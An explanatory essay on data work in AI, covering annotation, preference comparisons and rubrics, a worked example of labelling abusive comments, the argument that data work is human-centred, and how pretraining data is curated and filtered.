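# Data work in AI as human work: annotation, curation and domain knowledge

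## What annotation, curation and data work are

Data work is the human work of acquiring, designing, selecting, cleaning, labelling, grading and documenting data for artificial intelligence (AI). Most AI systems now in use are models, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a training program sets by running through examples. Engineers design the function and the training program, but the model's behaviour depends heavily on the examples, which people choose, clean and often label with the right answer. Anyone paid for this is a data worker, whether a student drawing boxes around pedestrians in photographs or an investment banker marking a spreadsheet that an AI system has produced.

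Curation is the part of data work that involves deciding what to include in a dataset, what to remove, and how to organise and describe it. Annotation means adding information to data so that a system can learn from it or be tested on it. The person who does this is an annotator. The company or researcher who commissions the work is the requester, who normally supplies guidelines, which are written instructions for applying each label. Advocates of "data-centric AI" hold that effort put into data work often improves a system more than effort put into the model.

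### Learning from examples

To train a model to flag abusive comments, a discussion site needs examples that each pair a comment with a label, "abusive" or "not abusive". The model turns each comment into a number between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the comment is abusive. If the model outputs 0.3 and the label is "abusive", the training program computes a large error and slightly shifts each of the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that would have brought the output closer to 1. After many thousands of corrections, the model reproduces the labels fairly well. If the examples were varied enough, it also does well on new comments.

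That last condition needs checking, because a model can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. Before training, the team sets aside some labelled comments as test data. After training, it compares the model's outputs on these comments with their labels. A wrong label in the test data has a different effect from one in the training data, because it causes a correct output to be counted as a mistake.

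Ground truth is the set of answers that a team treats as correct in training or testing. By 1972, remote-sensing researchers were using the term for observations made on the earth's surface, against which they could check an instrument's readings from above. The term is looser in AI, where physical observation can't settle questions such as whether a comment is abusive. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that the true value may be unknown or contested, or that no single true value may exist. Teams therefore often check other labels against gold labels, which cover a small part of the data and are frequently made by experts.

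Harvey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of annotation. *Labelling* means identifying or categorising something, such as naming the species of a plant in a photograph. *Evaluation* means judging something that already exists, such as picking the better of two chatbot answers. *Production* means making new data, such as writing a caption for a video. Comparing annotators with one another is a sensible check on labelling, since two who name different species for the same plant cannot both be right, but a poor check on production, since two different captions may both be good.

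### Preference comparisons and rubrics

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection of writing. This stage needs curators but no annotators, since the text itself contains the next fragment. At this point the model can continue a passage but is not yet much use for answering questions. Developers then train it on example answers, and after that usually on people's preferences, because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to define a good one.

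The standard procedure, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, starts with an annotator who reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and marks a preference on a scale, for example from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce this to a simple record of which answer won. They use the records to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

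P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer with a 2-point lead has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices annotators made. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can therefore grade an unlimited number of answers using a limited number of human choices. Lambert cautions that the winning answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

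A comparison also doesn't record why one answer was preferred. This matters less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. Legal advice and company valuations can't be checked this way, so developers have turned to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to educational assessment. As in schools, rubrics are meant to replace one overall impression with separate points that different graders can check with the same result.

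Each criterion in a rubric carries a weight, and the grader marks it as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. For example, an invented rubric for a company valuation might have three criteria: the valuation uses the latest annual report (weight 10), states its growth assumption (5) and gives the currency (3). An answer that meets the first and last earns 13 out of 18 points, or 72%. Real rubrics can be far longer. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers on 100 tasks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out work in many steps using files, databases and other tools. Experienced bankers wrote the rubrics, which average 150 criteria per task. Some rubrics also subtract points. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for finance and law, uses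 negative weights to penalise content that an answer should not contain.

People usually write or check the criteria, and a language model does the marking. In tests by Lau and colleagues, the AI grader reached 88.2% accuracy against bankers' marking, while bankers agreed with one another 84.6% of the time.

A score of this kind can serve as a reward in training, as a reward model's output can. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write 16 answers to each prompt, used a second model to score them against a rubric for that prompt, and trained the first model towards the higher-scoring answers. On a test of medical conversations, the best version scored up to 31% higher (relative) than a model trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10. In that version, the second model read the whole rubric and gave a single mark instead of adding up fixed weights.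 Language models wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers. On part of the data, human-written rubrics led to similar results (34.8%, compared with 35.9% for the model-written ones).

### One dataset from start to finish

In the discussion site example, the requester is the site's safety team, which wants 20,000 comments, each labelled "abusive" or "not abusive". The dataset is invented, but the work follows the stages that Harvey and colleagues found across annotation projects generally: task design, then managing annotators and collecting their labels, then quality assessment, then improvement and adjudication.

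Task design begins with the choice of comments. A random sample would contain very little abuse, so the project manager decides to add comments that users have reported, knowing that the mixture will no longer resemble the site. She also has to decide whether annotators see each comment alone or the whole thread, since "Nice work, genius" is a compliment under one post and a sneer under another. A researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed faced a similar choice with trial transcripts, which her team was annotating for gender stereotypes. Labelling whole exchanges instead of single sentences made it easier for annotators to agree, but a remark repeated three times within an exchange was then counted only once.

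The manager then writes the guidelines. She must decide whether it is abuse to quote an insult to complain about it, or to use a slur about one's own group in a friendly way. She must also decide how many such cases to cover before the document becomes too long to read. To find out what she has missed, she and a colleague label 200 difficult comments themselves and rewrite the guidelines wherever their labels differ. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends a pilot like this, followed by another with the annotators who will do the real work, because project managers tend to rely on knowledge that isn't in the guidelines. Only about 22% of the surveyed papers with human annotation mentioned a pilot.

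All ten researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said they had to decide who should do the labelling, and this was the biggest decision in managing annotators. The manager could use trained contractors, the site's own moderators, a language model, or crowdworkers, who take on small tasks through an online platform. She chooses contractors. She gives applicants a paid test of 30 comments, sets a passing score, and spends a day going through the guidelines with those who pass.

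During collection, the main decision is how to spend the labeling budget. Collecting three independent labels for each comment means 60,000 labels, and the same money would pay for single labels on three times as many comments. The manager prefers three labels per comment, and she sends the comments out in batches so that she can fix problems between them. She hides some comments that already have gold labels in each batch.

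After the first batch, the manager checks three things: how often the annotators gave the same comment the same label (inter-annotator agreement), how each annotator did on the hidden comments, and whether a sample of labels looks right when she reads it herself. One annotator has missed many of the hidden comments, and all the annotators disagree about sarcastic comments. The manager has to find the cause of each problem, because bad labels can come from careless work, vague guidelines, missing context or real differences in values. She retrains the one annotator. For sarcasm, she adds a paragraph to the guidelines and has all the sarcastic comments labelled again, which takes a week.

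Adjudication turns several labels into a final one. Suppose two annotators called a comment abusive and the third did not. The manager can go with the majority, ask a senior moderator to rule, or keep all three labels in the dataset. Among the papers in Klie and colleagues' survey where adjudication applied, 34% used majority voting, 14% had a person settle each case, and 46% did not make clear what they had done. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical abstracts on prion diseases, used discussion. Two annotators independently marked the same 70 abstracts, measured their agreement, and then settled their differences together. Afterwards they applied those decisions to the abstracts they had annotated earlier. The manager of the abuse project takes the majority label, so the model will train on "abusive". The dissenting label is preserved only if the team keeps the raw labels, as Klie and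 colleagues advise.

### How the work changed

For a long time, annotation for language research was the work of small groups of specialists, such as linguists who marked the grammar of newspaper articles sentence by sentence. Some projects, such as *PrionNER*, are still that small. Image recognition needed far more labelled data, and in 2006 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li set out to build the collection of labelled photographs that became ImageNet. Undergraduates began the labelling, and in 2007 Li moved it to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task was now small enough for almost anyone to do, and more than 49,000 workers labelled the 3.2 million images that formed the basis of ImageNet.

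Chatbots made evaluation a more prominent part of data work. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. Developers often buy these rankings from data companies. Lambert writes that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and may run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. He adds that the developer should expect to discard much of the early batches.

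By 2025 and 2026, much of the new demand was for professionals. Fortune (2026) described contractors at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, who used detailed rubrics to grade how well an AI system wrote a financial memo or drafted a legal brief. By August 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes three finance benchmarks for which experts write every question, write or check its rubric, and review the item before release. Financial questions go out of date, and updating them to a new date means going through the items again one by one, so *FinAutoRubric* explores generating the rubrics automatically under expert guidance.

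## The argument that data work is human-centred

Nearly every stage of the abuse project depended on somebody's judgement. One view is that this dependence reflects immature tools and that better engineering will remove most of it. The opposing view is that human judgement is part of what makes data usable at all, and that anyone who builds or regulates AI has to plan for it. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha, 2023) sets out the second view briefly. It is a review of earlier research on data quality and data work, and reports no new experiment.

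### Data-centric AI and its six principles

In what Jarrahi and colleagues call model-centric AI, a team cleans its dataset once and then adjusts the model's design and training settings until the score improves. In data-centric AI, the team keeps changing the data too. After each round of training, it traces the model's errors to faults in the data, repairs the faults and compares the new dataset with the old one. This continues after release because the world the data describes keeps changing.

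The idea became prominent recently because of a campaign by Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, although many of the practices are older. It suits companies that sell annotation. One of them, Scale AI, quotes Ng comparing preparing data to a chef preparing ingredients.

Three of the six principles concern method. A team should improve *data fit*, which is how well the dataset covers the situations the model will encounter. If a hospital trains a model on randomly collected intensive-care records to detect secondary infections, most of the patients will be uninfected, and the model may learn to miss infections. A team should also improve *consistency*, so that all annotators follow the same procedure, for instance by using borderline cases to clarify the guidelines. Finally, it should improve the data and the model together in repeated rounds, since a trained model's errors show where the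 data is weak.

The other three principles are about people. Principle 4, the human-centredness of data work, holds that people shape data at every step and are responsible for the consequences. They decide what counts as data, which odd values to discard as outliers and which answers to treat as ground truth, often without writing these decisions down. Teams also tend to pick datasets that are easy to get and clean, even when others would suit the question better. Cleaning can itself do harm. Engineers like to remove outliers because the model then scores higher, but if similar values turn up in real use, the model has been trained on cleaner data than it has to handle. Deciding which outliers to keep takes knowledge of the field as well as statistics. Jarrahi and colleagues therefore recommend systematic documentation, regular channels for feedback and continuous conversation with domain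 experts.

In Principle 5, Jarrahi and colleagues treat AI as a *sociotechnical* system, made up of technology and the norms, values and preferences of the people around it. They conclude that designers should aim to augment people rather than replace them, respect privacy, distribute benefits fairly and make systems understandable enough for users to steer. They also want specialists in human-computer interaction on data teams to find out what users need. Much of this goes well beyond data, and most of it is recommendation. Someone could agree that software embodies values and still think that replacing human labour is sometimes good.

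Under Principle 6, AI experts and domain experts should interact continuously and substantively. On this account, datasets work best when the two groups build them together for a particular purpose, because domain experts know the details of daily operations and how their field judges quality. In medicine, for example, patient data is hard to obtain and subject to strict privacy rules, so clinicians need to take part in collecting it. They should also help test the finished model on cases that reflect their practice. The principle extends to annotators, whom many developers regard as non-essential. Jarrahi and colleagues borrow a distinction between "annotation as a service", where the requester buys labels and moves on, and "annotators as collaborators", where engineers explain what they want and give feedback in every round.

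### Work that drops out of the account

Concern about overlooked human work in AI is older than today's models. In the 1980s many AI researchers built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning by applying formal rules. Knowledge engineers, usually graduate students, interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied these engineers and reported in *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) that they used the word "work" very selectively, leaving out some of their own activity, and that they studied the experts' work just as selectively. The rules were therefore incomplete, and the systems failed in real situations. The engineers saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe argued that their unexamined assumptions were also to blame.

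A student essay on her research, Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, lists some of these assumptions. The engineers relied on interviews and did not watch the experts at work. They missed tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot state. Most systems drew on a single expert, whom the engineers treated as representing the whole field. Roy objects that the tools were largely at fault, because engineers whose systems could store only formal rules naturally came to think of knowledge that way, and that researchers elsewhere in AI held broader views.

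Part of Forsythe's criticism doesn't apply to modern machine learning, because a model that learns from examples doesn't need experts to state their knowledge as rules. A radiologist can label a scan without explaining how she recognised the tumour. But a team that hires one radiologist still lets one person represent the field, and her label records even less of her reasoning than a rule would.

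In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People recognise work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and these indicators change with the setting. A summary of the article by the podcast Talking About Organizations distinguishes between work where only the product is visible, work where only the worker is visible, and work where both are hidden. Annotation is often the first kind. A researcher who downloads 20,000 labelled comments sees every label, but may learn nothing about who chose it or what they were unsure of.

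In *Data Vision*, Passi and Jackson (2020) studied people learning to analyse data. One of the researchers spent four months as a student in a graduate machine-learning course, and they also observed three workshops on analysing texts by computer. In the course, the instructor showed a picture of scattered dots and asked how many clusters there were. Most students said three. He pointed out that he had not yet told them what made two dots similar, so they had supplied a definition themselves.

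The workshops were messier. The group wanted to extract the characters' speech from 131 English Gothic novels, a genre they had chosen mainly because the texts seemed easy to get. A library curator decided which books qualified. The students wrote a short program that cut each text at every quotation mark and treated every second piece as speech. In the first novel they tried, it found only one quotation mark. They suspected a bug, but the novel did not mark quotations that way, and the single mark was a scanning error. Some authors used dashes for speech and others used them for unfinished sentences, so the students decided to ignore dashes. Then they noticed that the program had cut almost half the novels into an odd number of pieces, which looked wrong because quotation marks come in pairs. But paired marks always produce an odd number of pieces (four marks make five), so the novels with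 even numbers were the ones with problems. The session ended without a program that could reliably find the speech.

Passi and Jackson use "data vision" to mean the ability to organise the world so that algorithms can work on it, and to know when and how to adapt the standard method to the data at hand. They describe data analysis as rule-based but not rule-bound. Similarly, a chess player must follow the rules for how a knight moves but decides when to move it.

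The students were beginners, and an experienced programmer would have avoided the counting mistake. Passi and Jackson reply that learning to anticipate such mistakes is a large part of training. *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl's ethnography of computer-vision labs, also describes professional research, including building benchmark datasets, as work that depends on its particular circumstances. A current language model would probably find the speech much more reliably than the students' program did. It could also propose a list of Gothic novels, but someone would still have to decide whose definition of "Gothic" to use.

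Jarrahi and colleagues combine data vision with *human-centred data science*, which Guha and four co-authors set out in a 2022 textbook. On this view, data always comes from some context and makes sense only in relation to the people who produce, use and interpret it. Guha and colleagues reject the assumptions that a big enough dataset will reveal everything and that one can remove the human element from a database.

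### Data cascades

If developers neglect data work, their projects should suffer. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) examines this harm. Between May and July 2020, the team from Google Research interviewed 53 AI practitioners for about 75 minutes each. The practitioners worked in or on India (23), the United States (16), and Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda or Ghana (14). All were developing AI for uses where failure could harm living beings, such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection.

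The researchers define *data cascades* as compounding events that begin with a data problem and cause harm later. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. The researchers identified four main causes, and many interviewees had encountered more than one of them.

| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
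|---|---|---|
| The physical world is messier than the training data, or changes | 54.7% | Weather moves a traffic camera, and the model fails to detect violations |
| Developers lack knowledge of the field | 43.4% | Developers train a poaching model on records that omit most attacks |
| Partners who collect data have other priorities or little incentive | 32.1% | Doctors make recordings that are too short to analyse |
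| Organisations document data poorly | 20.8% | A medical robotics team loses four months of collected data |

Developers on a conservation project in India trained the poaching model to predict where poachers might strike. After they deployed it, patrollers told them the predicted locations were wrong. The developers worked through the problem with the patrollers and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrols were already short of resources, and concentrating them in the wrong areas risked driving poaching elsewhere.

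The usual test, on recorded attacks held out from training, would not have revealed the fault. Those records would have had the same gaps as the training data, so the model could have scored perfectly while missing every place where attacks had gone unrecorded. Sambasivan and colleagues use poaching to make the general point that a score measures only how well a model fits a dataset, which may itself represent the world poorly.

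The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who described a cascade, not the share of AI projects that suffer one. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, and the figures are self-reported. All the interviewees worked in AI development, as engineers, founders, scientists or managers, so the views of patrollers and nurses are second-hand.

The causes also differ in how well they support the human-centred argument. A camera that moves in the wind shows that data matters, but a team can deal with it by monitoring its sensors or adding noisy images to the training data, as a few interviewees did. Missing domain knowledge and poor incentives are more relevant, because these problems depend on who makes the judgements and under what conditions.

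Sambasivan and colleagues think teams could have avoided most cascades. The teams with the fewest cascades got feedback at every step, worked closely with domain experts, kept clear documentation and monitored incoming data. The researchers acknowledge that these habits are easier with more money and time. These teams may have had more of both, so it is hard to tell how much the habits themselves helped.

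Later research supports the finding that data work has low status. In *Everybody knows what a pothole is*, Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025) describe workshops they held with AI practitioners. The workshops did not test the 92% figure, but they report that people in the field often present data work as tedious and unskilled. They propose picturing AI development as a network instead of the usual one-way pipeline, because assumptions about a task feed back into how people organise it. A developer who thinks a task is simple may design it for interchangeable workers, give them no way to report difficulties and so keep thinking it is simple. They also argue that researchers who study biased annotators often fail to scrutinise the people who defined the task.

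In their 2021 study, Sambasivan and colleagues heard that clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data. This is now partly out of date, because the sums Mercor pays its contractors show that leading AI developers will spend heavily on good data, at least when they want professional knowledge. Their spending is little guide to the budget of a conservation project.

### The argument in six premises

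None of these authors sets out the whole argument step by step. A reconstruction needs six premises.

1. People select data by judgement. No dataset contains everything, so somebody decides what to include, with some purpose in mind.
2. Labels are interpretations. An annotator who marks "Nice work, genius" as abusive is applying a concept to a case, and no guidelines settle every case in advance.
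3. Competent people differ. Careful annotators who understand the guidelines sometimes label the same item differently, and neither has made a mistake.
4. Some of the judgements need domain knowledge. The patrollers could see an error that the developers could not.
5. Machines cannot fully supply the judgement. However much of the labelling software does, some decisions remain for people.
6. Working conditions shape the judgement. Pay, time and the chance to ask questions affect what people record.

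The first two premises do not make every label a matter of opinion. Calling a tree an oak involves interpreting what one sees, but the label can still be plainly wrong. The third premise therefore matters, because if all disagreement were error, a requester could deal with it through better training and majority votes, and would have no reason to care which competent person did the labelling.

Technical progress threatens premise 5 more than the others. An AI grader already agrees with bankers' marking about as closely as bankers agree with one another's, so the premise cannot mean that models are generally bad at judging. Its defenders have to say which decisions remain for people, and why. They might point to knowledge that models lack, such as where the unrecorded poaching took place, but a model could acquire that knowledge once somebody wrote it down. Or they might hold that the members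 of a discussion site should decide what counts as abuse there, however good a model's judgement is. Better models would not refute that claim, but it concerns who should have authority rather than what machines can do.

The sixth premise concerns the organisation around the worker. A startup founder told Sambasivan and colleagues about a community health worker in India who had once collected good data but later lost the motivation, and whose salary was 3,000 rupees a month either way.

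Jarrahi and colleagues argue that AI projects should pay crowdworkers fairly and give them more meaningful work, both for the workers' sake and because precarious work makes the data less reliable. They also want projects to involve domain experts throughout and build longer relationships with annotators. They recommend that teams record where a dataset came from and how they made it, and that outside auditors examine AI models for bias.

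Each conclusion needs an assumption that is not among the six premises. The staffing advice holds only where better judgement is worth paying for. A radiologist may be far better than a student at finding a small tumour but no better at telling a chest scan from a picture of a hand. Documentation helps only if somebody reads it and can act on it. The ethical conclusion needs a moral premise, which is easy to overlook because the word "human-centred" is ambiguous.

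### Three senses of "human-centred"

Jarrahi and colleagues use "human-centred" in three senses without separating them. Sometimes they mean that people do the work, as when they note that humans are involved in every step. Sometimes they mean that the data's meaning depends on people. A "1" in a spreadsheet stands for "abusive" only because somebody defined it that way and others read it that way. Sometimes they mean that people's interests should guide the work, as when they ask designers to meet the needs of marginalised and vulnerable groups.

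The last of these does not follow from the others. A security service might want to find dissidents by reading private messages. It could hire skilled linguists, pay them well, consult experts on the opposition, discuss every disputed label and document the dataset thoroughly. People would do the work, the meaning of the labels would depend on people, and all six premises might be true, but the service would still use the system to persecute the people whose messages it read.

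Ruling this project out requires a moral premise, for example that anyone who builds an AI system ought to give proper weight to the interests of everyone whose work goes into it or whose life it affects. Few people would reject this premise outright, but it leaves open whose interests should prevail when they conflict. One interviewee in Indian healthcare told Sambasivan and colleagues that a clinician who spends a lot of time entering data is not paying attention to the patient. The data may help later patients, while this one gets less attention. Understanding how people make data is not enough to decide whether that is acceptable.

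The moral premise also makes the case for good working conditions more durable. An employer who raises pay only because badly paid annotators make mistakes can lower it again once a cheaper method catches those mistakes. If the annotators' interests count in themselves, having a cheaper method doesn't justify cutting their pay.

A sceptic might call the claim that people do the work trivial, because people also pack boxes and nobody writes articles calling that work human-centred. One reply is that the fact, though obvious, is worth repeating because people can still neglect it when they plan budgets and training. A faculty member in the United States told Sambasivan and colleagues that computer scientists never receive training in data collection.

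A better reply is that data work is human-centred because it requires discretion, so it matters who does it. The students with their Gothic novels had no complete instructions to follow, since they discovered what the task required only by doing it. By contrast, two packers who follow the same instructions produce the same box, so their employer needs only clear instructions and enough people. The claim about discretion could be false, and it probably is for some tasks, such as copying printed numbers into a spreadsheet, where two people should type the same numbers.

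It is also no longer obvious that people do all the work. Language models wrote most of the rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, and they now do much of the grading too. Where a model labels the comments, the human-centred argument has to rest on the decisions people make around that step: which comments to collect, what to count as abuse, and whether the model's labels are good enough to use.

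## Curation as a series of choices

The manager of the abuse project could read a good part of her 20,000 comments, but nobody can do that with the text that trains a language model. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public collection of copied web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned Common Crawl's pages from before 2023 into a pool of 200 billion documents, on which researchers can compare ways of choosing training data. Reading each document for one second would take more than 6,000 years. If people select data by judgement, as the first premise holds, at this scale they do it mostly through rules and programs.

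### Sources and admission rules

Archivists still do much of their selecting by hand. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) describes how this works at the Hoover Archives in California. A mission statement names the subjects the archive exists to document, and a collection policy sets out what the staff will acquire and where they should look for it. When archivists find a set of papers, they judge whether it fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its origin is authentic and what it may be worth to later generations. They then go through it folder by folder and may discard items that are private or irrelevant. Committees set the mission and the policy, professionals carry out the other steps, and archivists record their decisions.

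Machine-learning researchers more often start from what is already online. At one 2019 conference on language technology, Jo and Gebru counted at least 21 papers that used Twitter, other social media or online news, judging by titles alone. They call this kind of collection "laissez-faire" and the archivists' approach "interventionist", and they don't claim that either is right for every project.

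Even laissez-faire collection needs a rule for what to include. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, OpenAI collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes, which left the judgement to whoever voted on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined a public copy of the dataset and found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The largest suppliers were the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post.

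Collecting more data doesn't necessarily fill the gaps, because some of them arise before collection begins. Jo and Gebru mention the Gestapo officers who burned their records at the end of the Second World War, and the social stigma that keeps many women in the United Arab Emirates from photographing their faces. A curator has to learn about such gaps from sources other than the data.

Archives are not a neutral example to follow, though. Until the 1960s they mostly kept the papers of governments and elites, and Gururangan and colleagues add that archives favoured the voices of colonisers over those of the colonised. Only part of the archival procedure also transfers to language models. A team training one could easily write a mission statement and a collection policy, but it can't appraise 200 billion documents one at a time.

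### Categories for people

Jo and Gebru use the United States census to show that categories for people change with the society that draws them up. In 1860 the options for race were "White", "Black" and "Mulatto". By 1890 they also included "Quadroon", "Octoroon", "Chinese", "Japanese" and "Indian".

ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li began, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. This worked well for dogs and furniture, but WordNet's nouns for people include slurs, insults and many traits that no photograph can show. In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford put a program online that labelled visitors' photographs with these categories, and some visitors saw themselves described in racist terms. The same year, ImageNet's own team reported that it had reviewed the 2,832 categories for people and judged 1,593 of them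 unsafe, because the word was offensive in itself or could be offensive when applied to a stranger. The team began removing these categories, along with about 600,000 images. Of the remaining 1,239, it found only 158 that people could readily picture.

The problem came from the list of categories, which the team had adopted whole. More careful labelling would not have solved it, because no photograph can be correctly labelled with a category that is an insult. For the first premise to cover cases like this, "judgement" has to include decisions people make by accepting someone else's list without checking it.

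### How a quality filter works

Much of the web is of little use for training, including menus, spam, privacy notices and fragments of code. Developers remove some of it with simple rules, such as dropping any page that lacks common English words like "the" and "of". Many then apply a quality filter, which usually works in four steps.

1. The developers pick *reference texts*, which stand for good writing, and a random sample of web pages to stand for the rest.
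2. They train a classifier, a small model that sorts items into classes, to tell the two apart. In a simple version, every word or short sequence of words gets a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of the reference texts.
3. The classifier adds up the weights for a new page and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, using the same formula that turns the gap between two reward-model scores into a probability. The higher the sum, the closer the score is to 1.
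4. The developers set a threshold and discard the pages that score below it.

The score therefore measures how much a page resembles the reference texts. These steps don't check whether the page is true or well argued. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no clear definition for this kind of data.

### Whose writing the early filters removed

OpenAI used such a filter for GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description, with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as reference texts. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which they could match to census data by ZIP code.

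Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored on average 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places also scored higher, but each of these effects was small. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was 1 point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The schools were also not a random sample, since they all used the same website template. The study supports the modest claim that the filter favoured writing from better-off places, although it wasn't designed to.

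The researchers also compared the scores with other standards of good writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the question an essay answered predicted its score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, while essays on travelling in groups scored poorly, perhaps because the travel essays drew on personal experience. Prize-winning plays and poetry scored below fan fiction.

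A cruder filter had a stronger effect. For C4, a web dataset that Google released in 2019, the developers deleted every page containing any word on a list of obscene or offensive terms. A 2021 study by Jesse Dodge and others found that this blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. They estimated that it had deleted 42% of the documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in white-aligned English. A program classified the dialects, so the figures are approximate, but a few errors could not explain such a wide gap. The disparity is also easy to explain, because the filter deleted pages regardless of who was using a listed word or why.

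### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Many recent filters select "educational" text instead of text that resembles Wikipedia. One example is the filter for FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset from 2024 that is still widely used. A large language model acted as an AI annotator, scoring a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 according to written criteria. Because running this model on the whole web would cost too much, the developers trained a much smaller classifier to imitate its scores. The filter usually keeps pages that score 3 or higher.

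In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how far such scores depend on style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents like Wikipedia articles, keeping the information and changing only the presentation. Average scores rose under all three classifiers they tried, with FineWeb-Edu's rising from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the documents had originally scored 2 or less but passed the threshold once rewritten. Master's students who applied the same criteria to 100 documents gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the large model. Those 100 documents were the ones whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

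Later projects often inherit these decisions. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a language model whose training outsiders can audit, drew about 80% of its training mix from web data. The project relied on the filters that came with two existing datasets. From one of them, FineWeb-Edu, it kept the quarter of documents that scored at least 3. A few criteria that another team wrote in 2024 therefore helped determine the model's training data.

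Other teams make more of the choices themselves. The developers of Solar Open, another recent language model, trained a scoring model on educational content that people had annotated. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the scoring model rated how well each document suited primary and grade school, and the developers narrowed the selection from the top 50% of documents to the top 35% as training went on. A team building a tool for lawyers might reasonably choose documents by a different standard.

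Thresholds don't carry over well either. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), which checked AI annotators against 511 documents scored by people, found that the same threshold keeps different amounts of text depending on which model did the scoring. Strict filtering is also a bigger problem for languages with less text online. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping the top 10% of Arabic documents left so little text that the researchers repeated it ten times to fill the training run.

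Researchers are now more open about what "quality" means here. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which uses ten current classifiers, uses the term to mean predicted usefulness in training. It describes this as only a stand-in for performance on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

### Duplicates and balance

Web collections are full of copies, and a model trained many times on the same passage tends to memorise it. Li and colleagues compared two programs for removing near-copies. They judged each program by training a model on its output and testing the model on 22 tasks, with scores rescaled so that random guessing earns 0 and perfect performance earns 100. The two scores were within 0.2 points of each other, so the team chose the program that worked better on large datasets. Choices like this give little support to the human-centred argument, because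 an engineer can settle them by measuring.

Balancing sources is less straightforward, because a source's reputation can be a poor guide to what it will add. Developers commonly add reputable sources, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, to their web text. When Li and colleagues did this with C4, the model's score rose from 23.7 to 25.9, but with their own, more strictly filtered web text, it fell from 31.1 to 29.9.

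Filters also change the balance of a dataset without anyone deciding on it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted documents into 26 subject areas and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored some, such as science, much higher than others. Choosing a threshold of 3 therefore also determines the proportion of science. Leaving copies in has a similar effect. *OPEN-1B* did not remove the overlap between its two main web sources, so a page that passed both filters could be included twice.

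### Description and upkeep

Later users can take account of these choices only if someone has written them down. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, turned the standards of archivists and data curators into a rubric for judging how well a dataset's creators have documented it. They tried it on 25 datasets from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. At first the reviewers often disagreed. Some took "reliability" to mean consistent performance, as an engineer would, but archivists use it to mean that a record can stand for the facts it attests to. One reviewer gave a dataset's discussion of ethics full marks, another gave it partial marks and a third gave it none. The team revised the rubric after each round and later had reviewers discuss their differences, and disagreements fell from 32% of ratings to 7%.

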